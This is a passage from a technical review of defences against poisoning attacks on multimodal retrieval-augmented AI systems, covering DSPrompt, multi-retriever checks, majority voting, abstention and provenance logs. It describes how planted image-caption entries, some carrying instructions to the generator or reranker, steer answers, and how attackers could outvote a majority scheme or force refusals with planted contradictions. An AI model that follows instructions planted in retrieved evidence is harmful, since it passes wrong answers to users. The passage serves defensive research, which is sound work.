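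Edemacu and Shokri also propose running several retrievers and distrusting entries on which they disagree. Their results suggest that this would work poorly against their attack. On WebQA, CLIP and FLAVA each retrieved the false caption for 89.1% of questions and OpenCLIP did so for 94.1%, so all three must have retrieved it for at least 72%. SigLIP retrieved the false caption for only 11.4% of questions, but it found genuine evidence for only 15.7% even before the attack. Rejecting entries that SigLIP did not retrieve would therefore also discard much genuine evidence.

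Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *DSPrompt*, changed the encoder instead. They inserted a few learned vectors, called soft prompts, into every layer of the image and text encoders and left the original parameters unchanged. The extra vectors add less than 1% to the encoder's size. Training repeats two steps, which can be written as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}(\theta;\delta^*)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \delta^*=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ s_\theta\big(q,(I+\delta,T)\big)$$

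Here $s_\theta$ is the similarity between a query $q$ and a planted entry, as measured by the encoder with soft prompts $\theta$. The attacker's step finds the perturbation $\delta^*$ that raises the planted entry's score the most. The defender's step then adjusts the prompts to rank that entry below genuine evidence. The loss also penalises moving genuine items far from their original positions. Because the attack changes along with the encoder, training can't fit the prompts to a fixed set of poisoned images.

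On Places365, a collection of photographs of places, poisoned entries had an average similarity of 0.68 with the query without the soft prompts, compared with 0.67 for genuine ones. With the soft prompts, the averages fell to 0.53 and 0.64. The next table shows how often the system gave the attacker's answer.

| Attack and dataset | No defence | RoCLIP | DSPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PoisonedEye*, Places365 | 81.15% | 26.03% | 6.66% |
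| *PoisonedEye*, ImageNet | 62.67% | 32.30% | 4.40% |
| Ha and colleagues, all questions, WebQA | 87.00% | 38.00% | 0.64% |
| *Poisoned-MRAG*, matched pairs, InfoSeek | 60.00% | 58.00% | 12.00% |

RoCLIP is a method for training robust encoders, but Liu and colleagues adapted it to rerank search results, so the RoCLIP column doesn't show how well an encoder trained with the method would do.

DSPrompt was trained only against attacks like *PoisonedEye*, so the last two rows are encouraging evidence that it can generalise. However, the planted texts used in training contained instructions to the generator, as do those in *PoisonedEye*, and the caption that Ha and colleagues use for all questions contains an instruction to the reranker. Since this retriever adds the image and text vectors together, the trained prompts may work partly by demoting text that contains instructions. A simple text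 filter might achieve some of the same benefit.

The WebQA row may also compare two different samples. The attack rates without DSPrompt are all whole percentages, as a test of 100 questions would produce, but the row also includes a rate of 0.64%, which is impossible with 100 questions.

The defence has drawbacks that the paper understates. The paper describes the extra time per query as negligible, but the average query time rose from 3.6 to 6.7 seconds. An operator would also have to recompute the vectors for the whole store. On WebQA, about a fifth of the answers no longer matched those from a clean store without the defence.

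During DSPrompt's training, the attacker adapts to the encoder, but the main results do not include a new attack on the finished encoder. That test is important because the training attacker takes only 20 gradient steps per image, and a real attacker could take many more. DSPrompt also assumes that a poisoned entry scores well for reasons unrelated to its content. But an unaltered picture of the Alder with a white seat is relevant to a question about the Alder, so an encoder that preserves genuine relevance should still rank it highly.

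### Showing the generator more entries

Extra entries give the generator something to compare with the false evidence. In the *Vis-Poison* tests by Liang and colleagues, attack success averaged over six generators fell from 70.6% with one image to 63.1% with three. The reduction ranged from 3.3 points for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to 11.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. The other images came from a general photo collection, so most of them probably showed different subjects. A genuine photograph of the same subject might have helped more.

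The test included only cases in which the poisoned image already ranked first. In normal use, a longer list also gives poisoned entries more chances to appear. For Yang and colleagues' attack, the share of searches that returned a poisoned entry was 32.6% with one result and 60.7% with three. As a rough illustration, combining these rates with those from *Vis-Poison* gives

$$0.326\times0.706\approx23\%\qquad\text{with one entry}\qquad\qquad 0.607\times0.631\approx38\%\qquad\text{with three}$$

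The two studies use different systems, and an entry ranked third may have less influence than one ranked first. Still, showing more entries can increase the total number of wrong answers even if each poisoned entry has less influence.

Ha and colleagues tested their attack on WebQA, where the generator received two entries. Their optimised entries reached the generator for 99.8% of questions but produced the attacker's answer for only 23.0%, compared with 56.8% on MultimodalQA. They suggest that the attack did less damage with two entries because a genuine entry beside the poisoned one let the model recover.

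That explanation can apply to only a minority of the WebQA questions. The system retrieved 10.9% of the genuine entries, and each question had two, so genuine evidence was present for at most about 22% of questions. Differences in the datasets and their scoring rules probably account for much of the gap.

An informed attacker can also prepare for a longer list, as Shereen and colleagues did by optimising a page alongside four others.

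### Separating the evidence

When a generator reads all its evidence at once, one poisoned entry can affect how it interprets the rest. A system can instead judge each entry separately before combining the evidence. *IRAG*, presented at the ACM Web Conference in 2026, applies this idea to image-text pairs. Liang and colleagues say it isolates the retrieved entries to reduce the influence of poisoned text. According to Liu and colleagues, *IRAG* also examines the images, checks whether they match their texts, and depends on several redundant references for each query.

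That last requirement is a serious limit. In a simple version of separation, the generator answers once from each of five entries, and the system takes the majority answer. If three genuine entries show that the Alder has a green seat, two poisoned ones can't outvote them. But a shop may have only one entry for the chair, and two planted by an attacker would then outvote it.

This simple version would also need to run the generator five times instead of once. An attacker who knew about the vote would try to plant more entries, so limiting the number of entries from each source could make separation more effective.

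### Ignoring doubtful evidence or reporting a conflict

Sometimes it is best not to use retrieved evidence. *Multimodal Adaptive Retrieval Augmented Generation through Internal Representation Learning* (2026) describes a classifier that decides when to use reverse image search results, to avoid evidence that looks similar to the user's picture but has the wrong meaning. *VaccineRAG*, by Sun, Wang and colleagues, also aims to make multimodal models less vulnerable to harmful retrieved samples.

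Ignoring the evidence is useful only if the model can answer without it. A model's training data may include how many toes a rooster has, but it is unlikely to include the colour of a small shop's chair.

A generator could instead report that the sources conflict. Hua and colleagues trained probes that could detect a mismatch inside the model, so training a model to use that information might help, at least for contradictions as plain as those in their tests. The training examples would need to include genuine entries with incomplete captions and changes over time, or the model might learn to report too many conflicts.

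Reporting a conflict prevents a confident wrong answer, but the user still doesn't get the right one. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the service could plant obvious contradictions about many products and make the assistant decline to answer. The operator would then need a way to find and remove the planted entries.

### Provenance and rollback

A provenance record lists who submitted an entry, when, and what they changed. Zuo and colleagues recommend signed logs, which make later tampering detectable, and saved copies of the knowledge base that an operator can restore. They also recommend letting clinicians reject any retrieved evidence that could affect a patient's care. They did not test these measures.

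Suppose a customer reports that the Alder's seat is green, not white. The shop's staff find the false entry, identify the account that submitted it, and check everything else from that account. They can also search past conversations for answers that used that account's entries. This procedure does not depend on how the attacker made the image or whether the caption agrees with it.

Restoring an old copy of the store can delete many good entries. If the shop adds 200 entries a day and discovers the attack after 30 days, restoring a copy from before the attack removes 6,000 entries, nearly all of them good. Removing only the suspect account's entries preserves the rest if the log is detailed enough and the attacker did not use many accounts.

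A signature shows who submitted an entry, but not whether the entry is true. An honest supplier can make a mistake, and an attacker can take over a trusted account. Provenance therefore works best when combined with review before publication for new accounts and for facts that could cause serious harm if wrong. Even then, a rollback can't undo what a user has already done on the system's advice. A shop can refund a customer who received a chair in the wrong colour, but in a hospital, a clinician needs to check the answer before treatment begins.
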